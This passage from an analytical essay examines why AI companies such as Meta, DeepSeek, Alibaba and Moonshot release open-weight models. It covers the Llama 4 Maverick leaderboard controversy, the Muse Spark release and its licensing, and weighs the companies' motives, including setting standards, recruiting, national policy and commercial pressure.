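Meta was the best-known developer of open-weight models after it released the first Llama in February 2023. In April 2025 it released two Llama 4 models, Scout and Maverick, and announced that Maverick had reached second place on LMArena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Meta had earned that score with what it called an experimental chat version, tuned for conversation, but released the weights of a different version. LMArena said Meta should have made this clearer, then tested the downloadable model, which ranked about 32nd.

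Meta's announcement did mention the experimental version, so the claim was accurate in the same narrow sense as DeepSeek's $5.576 million. Both companies published a true number about one thing, and many readers applied it to another. Outsiders corrected the mistake about Maverick within days because anyone could run the released model, but they cannot re-run V3's training to find out what the whole project cost.

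Meta had also announced a much larger Llama 4 model, Behemoth, and never released its weights.

### From closed Muse Spark to open Muse Spark

In April 2026 Meta replaced Llama with Muse Spark, a closed model that it described as "not suitable for open sourcing". It changed course again on 10 August, when it announced Muse Glimmer, a family of small models distilled from Spark, and promised to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Glimmer has 30 billion weights, runs on a single GPU and uses the permissive Apache 2.0 licence, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model*.

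Meta kept the promise on 15 October, 66 days later. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts model that uses 42 billion of its 816 billion weights for each token. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the version Meta had promised. The weights came with GPU routines for SGLang and support for further training, both on examples and by reinforcement learning. Meta gave the model extra safety training because of the risks of open weights and put detailed results in the model card, with a full evaluation report to follow.

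By then Spark was no longer Meta's best model. Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that the company had just launched the stronger Muse Wonder, which it wants to keep proprietary. Spark also has a more restrictive licence than the smaller Glimmer, which is free for everyone. Spark's licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", which let many developers use it free.

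Alibaba licenses its Qwen 3.8-Max models similarly. The version with 27 billion weights has an Apache licence, while the version with 2.4 trillion weights has commercial restrictions. Reuters' sources say Alibaba is also seeking a share of revenue from major users of its new model.

### What each motive would lead a developer to publish

Developers give reasons for openness, and observers suggest others. The reasons are easier to judge by what each would lead a company to release.

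| Motive | What the developer should publish | What it can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Making a rival's product cheap | Strong weights that any host can sell, and efficient serving code | Data, recipe and costs |
| Recruiting researchers | Difficult technical work, with the authors' names | Data and costs |
| Setting standards | Weights and tools that work everywhere, on terms that few companies have to negotiate | Data and costs |
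| Serving national policy | Whatever the government wants to promote, such as support for domestic chips | Facts that would embarrass it or invite sanctions |
| Following scientific norms | Data, code, failures and full costs | Only what law or privacy requires |
| Selling the model | Weights that are late, conditional or second-best | The best model, and anything that helps rival hosts |

Meta has the clearest reason to push down the price of rivals' products. Constellation Research argues that Meta can give models away because it earns its money from advertising, while OpenAI and Anthropic depend on selling theirs. Glimmer fits this strategy well. But Muse Wonder, which Meta has kept closed, would hurt rivals far more if every host could sell it. K3 fits the strategy even less, because a host that pays Moonshot 30% will probably charge its customers more. DeepSeek's MIT licence lets hosts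 compete freely on price, but they then also undercut DeepSeek, which has no advertising business to make up for lost sales.

Recruiting could explain why DeepSeek writes so much about its methods and so little about its data, since engineers admire algorithms more than lists of data sources. Its V3 report also names the contributors, though this helps competitors identify people to recruit. The evidence that publishing helps DeepSeek attract and keep staff is poor. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek-V4* cites a Chinese news report that DeepSeek lost important researchers to Tencent, ByteDance, Xiaomi and others. According to 36Kr's sources, the company sought outside money partly to keep and attract staff.

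What Meta did in October is largely consistent with an attempt to set standards. Spark Open worked immediately with the main serving engines and with chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and developers can adapt it with PyTorch, which Meta created. Nolan credits the Llama models with giving Meta influence over other developers even while its rivals earned more. Moonshot's preparations with hosts and its published infrastructure code also fit an attempt to set standards. Its demand for a contract does not, because a company that wants everyone to adopt its model shouldn't make the largest hosts negotiate first.

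Executives and officials mention national policy more than any other motive. In his August essay, Mark Zuckerberg wrote that the United States and its allies should lead in open-source AI. The essay is also lobbying, since he asked for looser rules on training data and distillation that would benefit Meta. RedMonk points to an $8 billion Chinese state investment fund that helps to subsidise DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai. ChinaTalk doubts that Beijing would pay the billions needed to keep their models open. State funding can't explain why DeepSeek uses the MIT licence, Moonshot demands contracts and Alibaba does some of each, since all three operate under the same government.

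Commercial pressure explains those differences better. Moonshot is preparing for the stock market, and Alibaba has a cloud business to protect. Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud division, said in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." DeepSeek is the exception. According to ChinaTalk, it neglected revenue for a year in favour of research and lost its lead in China partly as a result. DeepSeek released V4 under an MIT licence just as it was looking for money, when it could easily have justified a licence like K3's.

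That makes Liang's stated motive more believable than most. In a 2024 interview he said that DeepSeek's goal was artificial general intelligence, not products, and that China should become a contributor to technology "instead of freeriding". This wish to contribute is close to a scientific norm, mixed with national pride. It fits V4's permissive licence and detailed account of its algorithms, but not the omission of data sources, costs and safety tests.
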